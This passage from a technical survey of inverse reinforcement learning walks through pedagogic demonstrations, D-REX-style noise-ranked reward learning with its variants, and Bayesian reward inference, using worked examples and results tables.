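In their worked case, the human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ points and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more:

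| Human makes | Human's points | Robot then makes | Robot's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the human instead makes one of each, a robot that expects an expert infers that θ is exactly 0.5. This estimate is slightly wrong but leads to the better decision. The human gives up 0.02 points, and the pair gains 4.08.

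Making two staples leads to a total of 92 × (1 − θ) points, while making one of each always leads to 51. One of each is therefore better than two staples if θ is above 41/92 and, by symmetry, better than two paperclips if θ is below 51/92. The human should make one of each when θ is between these values (about 0.446 and 0.554), whereas an expert would do so only at exactly 0.5. The human gives up at most 0.11 points from their own production by doing this. The example proves that acting optimally for oneself can be a suboptimal way to teach a learner, even one that expects optimal behaviour.

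Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learns to navigate a grid with maximum-entropy IRL. Their teacher calculates which features of the grid (such as closeness to certain points) an observer of the true reward's policy would expect to see, and then chooses the trajectory that maximises

return − η × (squared distance between its feature counts and the expected ones)

In one example, an expert walked straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A teacher, who chose a path to show the robot what was rewarding, visited both good areas. Across 500 random rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot lost less return and inferred a more accurate reward after watching the teacher than after watching the expert. The teacher was designed for this learning algorithm, so the result shows what teaching can achieve when the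 teacher knows how the learner infers rewards. The robot did best when it expected a moderately noisy human, since many rewards share the same perfect trajectory and are hard to tell apart if the robot expects perfection.

Finding the best pair of strategies is difficult because a plan has to specify what the human would do under every possible reward. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) studied a cooking task in which each player can add one of three ingredients or nothing. With ten possible recipes, the standard method has to consider 4¹⁰ × 4, or about 4.2 million, joint choices per step. They reduced this to the robot's 4 actions by calculating the human's best response directly from the robot's plan. Their method also works for a Boltzmann-rational human. In the larger games they could now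 solve, the human deliberately took worse actions that were clearer signals, and the robot earned more reward because it interpreted them correctly.

### Choosing a few optimal demonstrations

A teacher can also keep every action optimal and choose only which situations to demonstrate. Suppose bread is worth 10 points, each minute of walking costs 1, and the walker from the bakery example can start anywhere in town. Setting off from 9 minutes away shows that bread is worth at least 9 points. Staying put at 11 minutes away shows that it is worth at most 11. After these two demonstrations, a trip from 5 minutes away adds no information about bread's value.

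Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Let w be the weights and μ(s, a) the expected discounted feature counts after taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If an optimal demonstrator takes a, then for every other action b

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

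Each such inequality rules out some possible weights. The algorithm lists the inequalities for the whole optimal policy and removes the redundant ones. It then generates candidate trajectories from every start state and repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining inequalities, until every inequality is covered.

An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes chose demonstrations that shrank the estimated volume of the feasible reward set. It can stop much too early, because if the teacher shows two equally good actions in the same state, the feasible set becomes a flat slice with no volume, although it may still contain many different rewards. On 20 random 9 × 9 grids, the volume method used 8.5 state-action pairs on average, left the learner choosing wrong actions in 18.6% of states and took almost three hours per grid. Brown and Niekum's algorithm used 17.2 pairs, left errors in 0.7%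 of states and took about a second.

Like any set of optimal demonstrations, even a perfect selection can't separate two rewards that have the same optimal policy in every state.

Brown and Niekum also built a learner that assumes its demonstrations were chosen to teach. It multiplies the usual Boltzmann likelihood by exp(−λ × gap), where the gap is the difference in informativeness between the demonstrations and the best set of the same size for the reward being considered. A reward therefore becomes less likely if the teacher left out a trajectory that would have taught it better. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random rewards, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. The demonstrations came from the selection algorithm, so the learner's assumption about its teacher was correct.

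### When teacher and learner misjudge each other

In the park example, suppose the learner expects a teacher with α = 3, but the walker is only crossing the park and happens to take the pavement even though the grass is open. A teacher would almost certainly have walked on open grass, so the learner lowers the probability that the grass is open to 3%. In the opposite case, a teacher takes the pavement because the grass is closed, and the learner mistakes this for ordinary performance. The learner then gives open grass a probability of 33%, so it correctly concludes that the grass is probably closed, but with too little confidence.

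The average log loss, taken over open and closed grass, shows how different the two mistakes are. Lower is better, and a learner who sees no demonstration scores 0.69:

| Demonstrator | Learner expects ordinary performance | Learner expects a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Performs | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Teaches (α = 3) | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Reading ordinary performance as a lesson is worse than having no demonstration at all. Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where both players share the payoff, this mistake is at least as harmful as the opposite one, reading a lesson as ordinary performance. A learner who expects ordinary performance is the best possible partner for a performer, so a learner who expects a lesson can't do better with that performer. If a teacher replaces the performer, the learner who expects ordinary performance does as well or better, because the teacher adapts to that learner.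 The proof assumes that the learner responds optimally to the demonstrator it expects and that trying to teach never makes the result worse.

They then tested both kinds of learner on the human trajectories from the coloured-tile experiment. As the theorem predicts, the learner that expected lessons did significantly worse with performers than the ordinary learner did with teachers. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the ordinary learner was at least as accurate as the one that expected lessons, although the difference was not significant. Expecting a lesson did help with simulated teachers that followed the model exactly.

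Differences between people explain part of this. The teaching model fit better than the ordinary model for only 70% of the participants in the teaching group. Simulating a mix of 70% teachers and 30% performers lowered the accuracy of the learner that expected lessons to 90% and hardly affected the other learner. This was not enough to change which learner was more accurate, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways.

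A more accurate model of the teacher may not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan construct a case with nine observations in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as another does, but gives the true rewards a joint probability of 0.125, compared with the other model's 0.148. The first model is better at predicting behaviour that already identifies the reward, but worse at predicting ambiguous behaviour. Teacher and learner can also settle on different codes. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) notes that there may be more than one stable way to match two signals to two meanings.

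Human learners seem less fragile. Ho, Littman and colleagues showed the 464 trajectories from the coloured-tile experiment to new participants and told half of them that the demonstrator was trying to teach. Trajectories from teachers raised the odds of judging a colour correctly by a factor of 1.5. Being told that the demonstrator was teaching raised them by a factor of only 1.14, and this effect did not differ significantly by whether the demonstrator really was teaching.

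### Artificial teachers and human pupils

Designers who control both the teacher and the learner can make their assumptions match. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) did this in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, using two simulated robot arms and 35 block-stacking goals. Suppose a green block lies close to a red one and the goal is to bring a distant blue block close to the green one. Moving the blue block may also bring it close to the red one, leaving the goal unclear, so the teacher should move the green block instead.

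To learn such habits, the teacher received an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from a successful trajectory. The learner practised inferring goals from its own trajectories in the same way. Together, these two techniques reduced confusion about goals and sped up learning, especially when there were few demonstrations. The teacher used its own policy, not the learner's, to check whether a demonstration made the goal clear, so the method depends on the two policies being similar.

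*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) reversed the roles and had people learn a robot's policy. One group saw deliberately wrong trajectories, based on earlier participants' common mistakes, and had to explain and correct them. A typical mistake was driving through mud after underestimating the penalty for it. Among 39 participants, the wrong examples had no significant effect on how well people predicted the robot's behaviour. Of the 30 who returned a day or so later, those who had corrected errors had improved slightly and the control group had got slightly worse, but this difference was not significant either. With only 10 to 12 people in each of these groups, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

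A robot can also rely less on the teacher's skill by asking questions. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) forms an initial belief about the reward from demonstrations and identifies the features they left unclear. It then asks the person to compare trajectories chosen to be informative about those features.

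## Adding noise to an imitated policy and ranking the results

Sampling actions from Q-values and choosing instructive demonstrations both require knowing the true reward. Often nobody can write that reward down, and the only data are a few mediocre recordings of someone attempting the task. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which generates worse demonstrations from such recordings. D-REX trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of noise to its actions, and assumes that its behaviour gets worse with each increase. It then learns a reward from the resulting ranking, so no person has to rank anything. A policy trained on this reward can outperform the demonstrator.

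### From a few recordings to a reward

The first step is behavioural cloning. Brown and colleagues trained the clone on a single recording of 1,000 steps for simulated robots, and on ten recorded games for Atari. A clone usually performs about as well as the demonstrator does on average.

The second step applies random replacement to the clone at several noise levels ε. In the Atari games, the researchers recorded 100 trajectories, 20 at each of five noise levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). For the robots, they also recorded 100, with five at each of 20 levels from 0 to 0.95.

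Every trajectory then ranks above every trajectory with more noise, which gives 4,000 ordered pairs for an Atari game. D-REX learns from these pairs with the group's earlier method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), and differs from it only in ranking trajectories by noise level instead of starting from demonstrations that a person has ranked. T-REX uses the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section to train a network that scores single states, so that the higher-ranked trajectory in each pair gets the higher total score.

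The network compares short clips. For Atari, the researchers cut 40,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 200 frames long. In each pair, the clip from the less noisy game started at the same point in its game as the other clip, or later. They also blanked out the on-screen score so that the network couldn't use it to rank the clips. For the robots, they left out pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because the labels on such pairs are less reliable.

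Finally, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO trains a new policy on the learned reward. This reward tends to be low for states common in noisy runs and high for those common in clean runs, while features that appear equally often at every noise level have little effect on it. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the learned reward fell sharply just before a collision with an enemy, although nobody had labelled collisions as bad.

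### When the learned policy must beat the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for outperforming the demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, and differs from the true reward by at most e in any state. Let d be the largest difference between the learned policy and the optimal policy in the discounted count of any feature. The learned policy beats the demonstrator if

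optimal return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

The right-hand side bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the optimal one. Differences in the features the two policies visit account for at most d of the gap. Errors in the estimated rewards add at most e per step for each policy, or 2e/(1 − γ) in total after discounting. If the demonstrator falls short of the optimal policy by more than this bound, the learned policy must outperform the demonstrator.

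Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. If d = 0 and the learned reward has an error of 0.01 per state, the learned policy is guaranteed to outperform any demonstrator more than 2 points below the optimum. With an error of 0.1, the demonstrator must be more than 20 points below it. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat, provided the reward is equally accurate. If PPO finds the best policy for the learned reward, one can drop d, because that policy collects at least as much learned reward as the truly optimal one does.

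Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward, and it leaves open whether a ranking by noise makes e small. A second result concerns how quickly rankings narrow down the reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each ranked pair rules out all the weights on one side of a plane, leaving a half-space. If each pair on average removes half of the wrong rewards that remain, a share of 1/2^k is left after k pairs. Removing x% of the ambiguity then takes

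k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

pairs. This is 3.3 for 90%, 6.6 for 99% and 10 for 99.9%, so about seven comparisons would remove 99% of the ambiguity.

The calculation assumes that pairs are drawn at random from all possible trajectories and ranked correctly by true return. Brown and colleagues say this is infeasible and offer noise as a heuristic replacement. Trajectories from one noisy clone resemble each other, so thousands of pairs can each rule out almost the same rewards. The labels also rank trajectories by noise level instead of return, and a wrong label can rule out the true reward.

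### What the noise adds to the demonstrations

The walk to the bakery shows how little such a ranking may reveal. A clone of the walker who always takes the street, with noise levels of 0.3 and 0.9, chooses as follows:

| Noise level | Street | Park | Stay in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

We then draw one trip at each noise level and label the less noisy one as better. The draw gives a street trip labelled better than a park trip with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the reverse with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, a ratio of six to one. The ratio is the same for the street against staying in, while the park and staying in are each labelled better than the other equally often. The loss is therefore lowest when the street scores ln 6 ≈ 1.79 above the other two plans, which tie.

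These scores are the same whether bread is worth 10 points or 6, so we cannot distinguish the two rewards with any number of such labels. The random actions do not depend on the reward, and the ranking depends only on the clone, the environment and the assumption that noise is harmful.

If the demonstrator had always gone through the park, the same calculation would make the park's reward 1.79 higher than the street's, and an agent trained on that reward would keep taking the longer route. D-REX can correct mistakes that resemble random noise, because the learned reward favours behaviour with even less noise, but it can also reinforce a consistent mistake.

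### Results on nine tasks

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on seven Atari games and two simulated MuJoCo robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. Partly trained PPO agents provided the demonstrations. For the Atari games, the researchers also trained agents on a survival bonus of 1 point per step, to check whether D-REX had learned more than how to stay alive.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | Survival bonus |
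|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

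D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, by 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah. It also beat GAIL, which trains a policy to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator, on every task except Hopper and Pong. However, each D-REX result is the best of three training runs by the true reward, so a user without access to that reward could not have picked the best run.

The survival bonus alone was enough to beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so success on those games is weaker evidence about the learned reward. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence because an agent can make an episode last indefinitely by doing nothing. The survival bonus led to scores of 0 and 1 on these games, while D-REX learned to play both.

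On Q*bert, the D-REX agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The demonstrator had averaged 770 points, so its recordings give little reason to think that exploiting the loophole was its goal. The agent's higher score on this game is therefore weak evidence that D-REX inferred the demonstrator's goal.

D-REX failed on one game, Pong, where its agent lost while the clone won on average. Heat maps showed that the reward network responded to the ball and paddles, but also to artefacts outside the playing field.

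### When more noise makes behaviour better

Brown and colleagues assume that more noise means worse behaviour, which they call a weak assumption. In their tests, the clone's average return fell almost steadily as they raised ε. They also argue on theoretical grounds that if a clone picks the best action in 80% of states and there are many actions, replacing half of its actions with random ones lowers this to about 40%.

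This argument is based on the number of mistakes, without accounting for how much each one matters, and it assumes the clone is equally reliable in every state. The researchers also give an upper limit on the clone's loss of return. This limit grows with ε, but that does not prove that the loss itself grows.

Their Breakout experiments provide a counterexample. After losing a ball, the player has to press a button to launch the next one. A clone without noise may get stuck for the rest of the game because it never presses the button. With four possible actions and ε = 0.02, random replacement makes the clone press it about once every 200 steps, so play continues. A little noise therefore improves the behaviour, and a ranking that included ε = 0 would put the stuck clone on top. The researchers avoided this by setting the lowest Atari noise level at 0.02.

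For each game, the researchers also added four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them below all the others. Without these recordings, the learned reward often gave a small positive score for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen collecting it. This fix relies on knowing that inaction is bad in these games, and the researchers note that inaction might be the best choice in very risky tasks.

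The order can also reverse completely. The half-trained walker from the section on Q-values stays at home every Saturday, for a return of 0. Random actions sometimes take it out of the house, so with bread worth 10 the average return rises to 0.7 at ε = 0.3 and 2.1 at ε = 0.9. D-REX would rank these runs backwards. The method rules out this case by requiring demonstrations that are better than random behaviour, but a user without a reward function has to judge that by eye. Even when a demonstrator meets the requirement, the clone can get stuck.

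### Fitting a curve to the damage

A correct order still leaves out how much worse one run is than another. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, illustrate this with three trajectories of increasing noise and scores r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the D-REX loss is lowest when

σ(r₂ − r₁) = σ(r₃ − r₂)

so r₂ lies exactly halfway between the other two. The middle trajectory gets the same score whether the three noise levels are 0%, 1% and 100% or 0%, 50% and 100%.

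This somewhat overstates the problem, because it gives every trajectory its own score. A real reward network scores states, and runs with 0% and 1% noise share most of their states. In the bakery example, the gap between the street and the park shrinks from 1.79 to 0.37 if the noise levels are 0.3 and 0.4 instead of 0.3 and 0.9. But the gap still depends only on how often noise changes the route, not on the minutes lost.

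Chen and colleagues measured the actual damage by adding noise to well-trained agents in five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks. The results followed an S-shaped curve with four parameters:

return at noise ε = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀

The parameter c sets the height of the curve, k its steepness, x₀ the noise level where it changes fastest, and y₀ its vertical position. The fitted curves had an average R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.812 under the assumption they attribute to D-REX. But an optimal policy can't gain from random actions, so these fits are limited evidence about clones of poor demonstrators.

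Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR) has to estimate the curve relating noise level to return without knowing the true returns. It first runs adversarial IRL, which learns a rough reward that separates the demonstrations from a policy's behaviour while training the policy to maximise that reward. SSRR then adds noise to this policy, scores the resulting runs with the rough reward, and fits the curve to those scores. Finally, it trains a new reward network so that its total for each run matches the curve at that run's noise level. Fitting the curve smooths out some errors in the rough reward, but it can't correct a wrong overall trend.

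The rough reward is also unreliable for behaviour it has never encountered. Chen and colleagues therefore added noise to the policy during adversarial training as well, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL. They tested both ranking and curve fitting on runs from a clone and from Noisy-AIRL, and measured how closely the learned rewards correlated with the true ones:

| Task | Ranking, clone (D-REX) | Ranking, Noisy-AIRL | Curve, clone | Curve, Noisy-AIRL |
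|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | 0.880 | −0.050 | 0.940 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.621 | 0.199 | 0.649 | 0.970 |

On Hopper, the reward was good with either loss when the runs came from Noisy-AIRL, but useless with either loss when they came from the clone. On Ant, the high correlation required both the fitted curve and the Noisy-AIRL runs. So the gain over D-REX comes partly from starting with a better imitation of the demonstrator.

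Policies trained on SSRR's rewards earned 2.6 to 3.4 times the demonstrators' average return, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. For both methods, the researchers trained policies on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward. That selection again requires knowing the true reward.

They also taught a real robot arm to play a topspin stroke in table tennis, using five weak strokes they demonstrated by guiding the arm by hand. Uniformly random speeds were unsuitable for a physical arm, so they added smooth random bumps to each joint's speed, with more bumps at higher noise levels. The learned policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did, and the ball's downward acceleration, which increases with topspin, was 14% higher. These averages cover only successful strokes, which made up 75% of the policy's attempts.

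### Using the distance between noise levels

A second way to use the size of the noise avoids fitting a curve. Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, assume that the difference in return between two runs is proportional to the distance between the policies that produced them. They measure this distance by how much the action probabilities differ. For two noisy versions of the same clone choosing among n actions, it is

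|ε₁ − ε₂| × (1 − 1/n)

so the distance is just the gap in noise, up to a constant. Their method trains the reward network to represent runs with similar noise levels in similar ways and runs with very different levels in different ways. It adds the ranking loss to put the runs in order. A transformer network also lets the score of each step depend on the surrounding steps.

To support the assumption, Li and colleagues prove that the returns of two policies differ by at most 2r/(1 − γ)² times the largest distance between the policies in any state, where r is the largest absolute reward. This bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1 and a distance of 0.25, it allows a difference of 5,000, although no two returns in such a task can differ by more than 200. The S-shaped curves of Chen and colleagues also contradict strict proportionality, since equal increases in noise reduce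 performance by very unequal amounts.

The method still worked well. On HalfCheetah, given a demonstration with a return of 1,129, it reached 4,956, compared with 1,991 for SSRR and 1,724 for D-REX. On Hopper, it reached 2,073, compared with 1,477 for SSRR and 1,316 for D-REX. SSRR's lead over D-REX was much smaller here than in its inventors' tests, which used different demonstrations and a different learning algorithm.

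On HalfCheetah, the rewards learned by the new method and by SSRR correlated almost equally well with the true reward (0.989 and 0.986), but one led to two and a half times the return of the other. A high correlation on recorded trajectories is therefore a poor predictor of what an agent will do when it optimises the reward.

Li and colleagues also removed the distance loss to see how much it contributed:

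| Task | D-REX | Transformer and ranking | With distance loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,724 | 1,898 | 4,956 |
| Hopper | 1,316 | 1,421 | 2,073 |
| Space Invaders | 806 | 1,388 | 1,641 |
| Breakout | 234 | 261 | 262 |
| Pong | 1.3 | 19.8 | 17.8 |

The distance loss produced most of the improvement for the two robots, while the transformer produced most of it on Space Invaders and Pong. In Pong, the transformer nearly reached the maximum lead of 21 points using the same kind of rankings as D-REX. Noise rankings can therefore contain enough information to play Pong, so the reward network is a likely cause of D-REX's failure. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Increasing the number of consecutive steps that the transformer processes from five to ten lowered the HalfCheetah return from 4,956 to 2,884.

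According to Li and colleagues, a 2021 study of SSRR by Cui and co-authors found that its success came mainly from giving noisier behavior a lower reward, and less from the exact form of the reward function. The HalfCheetah results suggest that the size of the noise gap can still matter a lot.

### Modelling mistakes as misjudged rewards

A third repair explains demonstrators' errors differently. In *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, Huo, Wang and Xu suppose that the demonstrator misjudges the reward of each action by a random amount and then picks the action that seems best. If these errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the demonstrator's choices are approximately a softmax of Q*, for the reason given in the section on Q-values. The theoretical model behind their method, LERP, is therefore a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

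The data, however, come from the same procedure as in D-REX. LERP can't add noise to the true reward, which it does not know, so it clones the demonstrations and replaces actions at random. Such replacements ignore how costly a mistake is, unlike the errors in the theory. The practical change is in the loss, where LERP divides the difference between two predicted returns by

√(log ε₁ − log ε₂)

with ε₁ as the higher noise level. The divisor is 1.27 for noise levels of 0.25 and 0.05 but 0.49 for 0.95 and 0.75. To be equally confident in both labels, the network has to put the first pair 2.6 times as far apart as the second, although both differ by 0.2 in noise. LERP therefore assumes that noise does most of its damage early, when the behaviour is still fairly clean. The formula needs an adjustment at ε = 0, which is one of the levels in the robot tasks, because log 0 is not a finite number.

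On pairs of runs the reward network had not seen in training, LERP identified the less noisy run 92.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for D-REX. For the pairs with the most similar noise levels, the figures were 82.0% and 76.3%. LERP led to the highest return among the imitation methods on 10 of 12 tasks. The exceptions were Q*bert, where D-REX did far better, and Ant, where GAIL was best and LERP did worse than a plain cloned policy. On Pong, D-REX scored −20.6, about the same as random play, and LERP scored −8.2, which is also a losing score.

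Huo and colleagues also checked the learned rewards on runs by agents that outperformed the demonstrator. On Hopper, the correlation between predicted and true returns was above 0.98 for both methods on the noisy training runs. On the better agents' runs, it was −0.91 for D-REX and −0.62 for LERP, so both rewards tended to give lower scores to runs with higher true returns. The LERP agent nevertheless reached a return of 2,809, nearly three times that of the clone. Accurate predictions on noisy runs thus do not guarantee accurate predictions on better runs, which a method needs if it aims to beat the demonstrator.

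### Recent use and criticism

Ranking by noise is better justified when the goal is to imitate a style, because the reward only has to measure similarity to the demonstration, so a noisier run is worse almost by definition. de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, used D-REX to score how closely a robot follows a demonstrated path around a person. In the demonstration, the robot approaches to within one metre, circles the person clockwise and then heads for its goal. The researchers replayed this pattern 1,000 times among randomly placed obstacles, cloned it, and recorded runs with ε between 0 and 0.2.

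The learned reward was one of three objectives whose weights a user could change without retraining the robot. The other two were keeping a distance from the person and arriving quickly. A separate reward for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions stayed fixed, so the robot did not depend on the noise ranking for safety. In 3,300 simulated runs with a stationary person, the robot always reached its goal without a collision. With full weight on the demonstration, its path stayed close to the demonstrated one, with an average Fréchet distance (a measure of how far apart two paths get) of 0.41 metres. The policy also worked on two real robots, but it followed the demonstration less closely when the person was walking.

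In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticise D-REX for assuming that performance declines steadily as noise increases, which may not happen in more complex tasks. They also object that D-REX learns its reward once and keeps it fixed. As the new policy improves, it reaches states that neither the demonstrator nor the noisy clone visited, where the reward may be wrong. They did not include D-REX in their experiments, so they have not tested either objection directly, although the negative correlations on Hopper support the second.

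Their alternative uses existing differences in skill between demonstrators instead of creating them with noise. It learns to score actions by how likely they are to be optimal, and keeps updating the scores while the new policy trains. It needs three things that D-REX does not: several demonstrators of different skill, some optimal actions in the data, and at least one answer from an expert to establish which group of actions is the good one.

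Updating the reward also carries risks. During training, Pan and colleagues' method repeatedly revises which recorded actions it treats as optimal, and stops once the selection stabilizes. In a test on Ant where only about 10% of the recorded actions were optimal, the resulting policy had a return of 5,932, compared with 3,316 without any revision. When revision continued throughout training, the return fell to 1,018 because the policy had become so good that the scoring network could no longer reliably distinguish its actions from the optimal ones.

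## Inferring the reward when skill is known, bounded or estimated

Ranking noisy runs requires knowing only which run is worse. With information about how often, or how badly, a demonstrator goes wrong, a learner can infer much more about the reward. The easiest case is a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known β, because Bayes' rule then applies directly. If β is unknown, the learner can use an upper bound on how much return each demonstrator loses, or estimate the skill and the reward together.

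### A known β

This example uses the same three candidate rewards as the first section: bread worth 10, bread worth 6, and zero for everything. Each has a prior probability of one third. Observing a flawless walker left the two bread rewards equally probable. Now the walker is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and, over five Saturdays, takes the street four times and stays in once.

| Reward | P(street) | P(stay in) | Likelihood of the record | Posterior |
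|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread worth 10 | 0.947 | 0.006 | 0.0051 | 7% |
| Bread worth 6 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.0642 | 87% |
| Zero for everything | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.0041 | 6% |

Each likelihood is P(street) to the fourth power, multiplied by P(stay in). Dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three gives the posterior. If the walker had taken the street all five times, the 10-point reward would have had a posterior of 81%.

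Every row of the table needs its own Q-values. On this map one can find them by adding up the minutes, but in a larger task a program has to run value iteration again for every candidate reward. It also can't list all the candidates if every state has its own unknown reward. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, therefore moves through the possible rewards at random. At each step it changes the current reward slightly and solves the task for the new reward. It always accepts a more probable reward, and accepts a less probable one with a probability equal to its posterior probability divided by the current reward's. The rewards it visits eventually form a sample from the posterior, but this can require solving the task thousands of times.

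ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposes Q-values instead and computes the reward from them. It does this by subtracting the discounted value of the best continuation from each Q-value, as in the section on Q-values. If a proposal gives the street a Q-value of 5 from home and walking on from there a Q-value of 7, the first half of the route has a reward of 5 − 7 = −2. The program never has to solve the task, because the likelihood depends only on the Q-values and the prior only on the reward. It can also compute how the posterior changes with each Q-value, which lets it make large moves that still have a good chance of acceptance.

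Bajgar and colleagues measured the seconds needed for each effectively independent sample in small grids:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with large moves | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Both PolicyWalk versions solve the task for each candidate. The last two rows therefore show the benefit of starting from Q-values, a factor of 24 in the largest grid.

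In the smallest grid, one corner gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and the tile next to it gave −30. PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching posteriors, which allowed slightly negative rewards for the corner, but only if other tiles had negative rewards too. This is because an agent may head straight for the corner either to collect a reward or to avoid further penalties by ending the episode. AVRIL, a faster method that keeps a single estimate of the Q-function, produced a much narrower posterior in which the true rewards of both tiles were extremely unlikely.

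On three control tasks, ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL to get close to expert performance, but it took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. The researchers took these demonstrations from AVRIL's developers and assumed that β was 3.

Their newer method, QVIRL, avoids the slow sampling. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues train a network to output a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, along with the correlations between Q-values. The correlations matter because raising all Q-values in a state by the same amount doesn't change the demonstrator's choices, so the data can determine the differences between Q-values precisely while leaving their overall level uncertain.

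Uncertainty about the difference between two actions' values has the same effect on QVIRL's predictions as a lower β. With β = 3 and a difference of exactly 1, the better action is chosen with probability 0.953. If the difference instead has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, QVIRL's approximation gives 0.825. QVIRL is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels.

### A limit on lost return

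Kim and colleagues do not model how demonstrators choose actions. Instead, the researcher specifies an upper bound, ε, on the return each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. This differs from the noise level in earlier sections, which is the probability of a random action. A demonstrator with a noise level of 0.2 may lose almost no return in a task where mistakes matter little, but nearly all of it next to a cliff.

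Let d(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The policy's return, on a scale where the shares add up to 1, is the sum of r(s, a) × d(s, a). If demonstrator k has the shares d_k and the bound ε_k, then every other policy's shares d must satisfy

Σ r(s, a) × (d(s, a) − d_k(s, a)) ≤ ε_k

This is a linear constraint on the reward, and there is one for every possible policy. Kim and colleagues replace these constraints with a short list of inequalities that linear programming can solve. The feasible reward set contains the rewards that satisfy the constraints of all demonstrators, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

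*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had already shown that suboptimal demonstrators can greatly reduce the ambiguity about the reward if an optimal demonstrator is also available. Kim and colleagues do not require an optimal one.

Suppose bread is worth 10 points, which the observer doesn't know. One demonstrator always goes through the park and loses 3 points compared with taking the street. Another always stays at home and loses 5. Neither takes the street, but the observer knows that the first loses at most 3 points and the second at most 5.

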